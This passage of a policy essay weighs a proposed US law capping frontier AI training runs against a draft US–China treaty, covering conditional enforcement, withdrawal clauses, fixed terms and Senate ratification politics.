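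Sacks's point about costs is a good reason to exempt small developers, and a high computing threshold would exempt most of them. His point is a weaker reason to have no law, since few small companies could afford the training runs Amodei wants the government to be able to stop. An exemption is somewhat risky because people can download smaller models and strip out their safeguards. Anthropic could still gain from rules that slowed its rivals, but the same rules would give the government power over Anthropic's next model.

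Other critics think Amodei already has too much influence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A law passed by Congress would meet much of this objection, unlike the voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House on 29 September.

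### Does a domestic law have to come first?

The president can legally sign an agreement with China before Congress passes a domestic law, but the United States cannot comply with an agreement that limits companies until Congress passes one. Passing the law early would also show Chinese negotiators that American rules applied to American companies, which Chinese state media had made a condition for talks. Senators would know what they were agreeing to, as they did with the 2022 refrigerant treaty.

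The main argument against the United States slowing down first is that Chinese companies would not slow down too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts that a domestic slowdown is not enough, because making superintelligence safe would probably take many years and the American lead is much shorter. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that lead at around seven months. Lifland still wants the United States to pause first, to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

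Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to coordinate with China while keeping export controls. Lifland's plan would be very hard to get through Congress, because legislators would have to give up part of the US lead before China has promised anything.

A conditional law would avoid much of this dispute. Congress could create the agency, the reporting rules and the inspection procedures immediately, but have the training cap take effect only after the president certified that China had accepted and begun to apply an equivalent cap. In 1892, the Supreme Court upheld a law that depended on a presidential finding about other countries' conduct. As with the 1985 nuclear agreement, though, a president who disliked the cap could refuse to certify.

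Amodei's law would provide much of the legal authority needed to carry out the draft treaty, but not all of it. The law would allow the government to block a training run that looks dangerous, while the treaty would require it to block every run above a fixed size, so the law would have to authorise such a blanket limit explicitly. It would also need rules for gathering chips and admitting Chinese inspectors, which Amodei's five principles do not mention.

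Neither kind of law is close to being enacted. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thinks the new Democratic majorities could pass AI rules but expects the White House to resist.

### Time limits and exits

The draft's withdrawal clause would probably lose it votes in the Senate, because few senators would accept a treaty that required the United States to dismantle its AI industry in order to leave. A departing country would have to move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad to a place the council approved, or make them permanently inoperable. Since the council works by consensus, China would have a say in where American chips went. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be difficult because one departure could restart the race.

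Finke proposes much easier terms, assuming an agreement that limits the computing power used in training:

- The agreement lasts five years.
- During that time, a new organisation works out the conditions under which it would be safe to relax the limits.
- If the members cannot agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it end.
- A country may leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

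The four-month notice period for withdrawal is based on how quickly a data centre can be built. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement might start building one large enough to catch up. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members could leave before it was finished. In a sample of 86 international agreements, only 28% had a notice period of four months or less.

A fixed term would avoid one objection to the nuclear test ban, which was that it had no end date. With a built-in extension clause like New START's, the treaty could be extended without a new Senate vote. A five-year term would also let senators support a limit without having to predict how dangerous AI will be in 2040.

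Finke acknowledges that a fixed term has a drawback. Companies that expected the limits to end could spend the last year preparing a much larger training run, and everyone with an interest in the outcome would lobby at once. The default would favour those companies, because the agreement would end unless its members agreed to extend it. A safer version would continue the limits for two years unless a member objected, though some senators would see that as a way to bypass their vote.

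Congress would also have to decide whether the American law should expire when the agreement ends. If the law stayed in force, American companies could be the only ones still under the cap. Senators would find automatic expiry easier to support, but a president could then free every American laboratory from the cap by giving China four months' notice.
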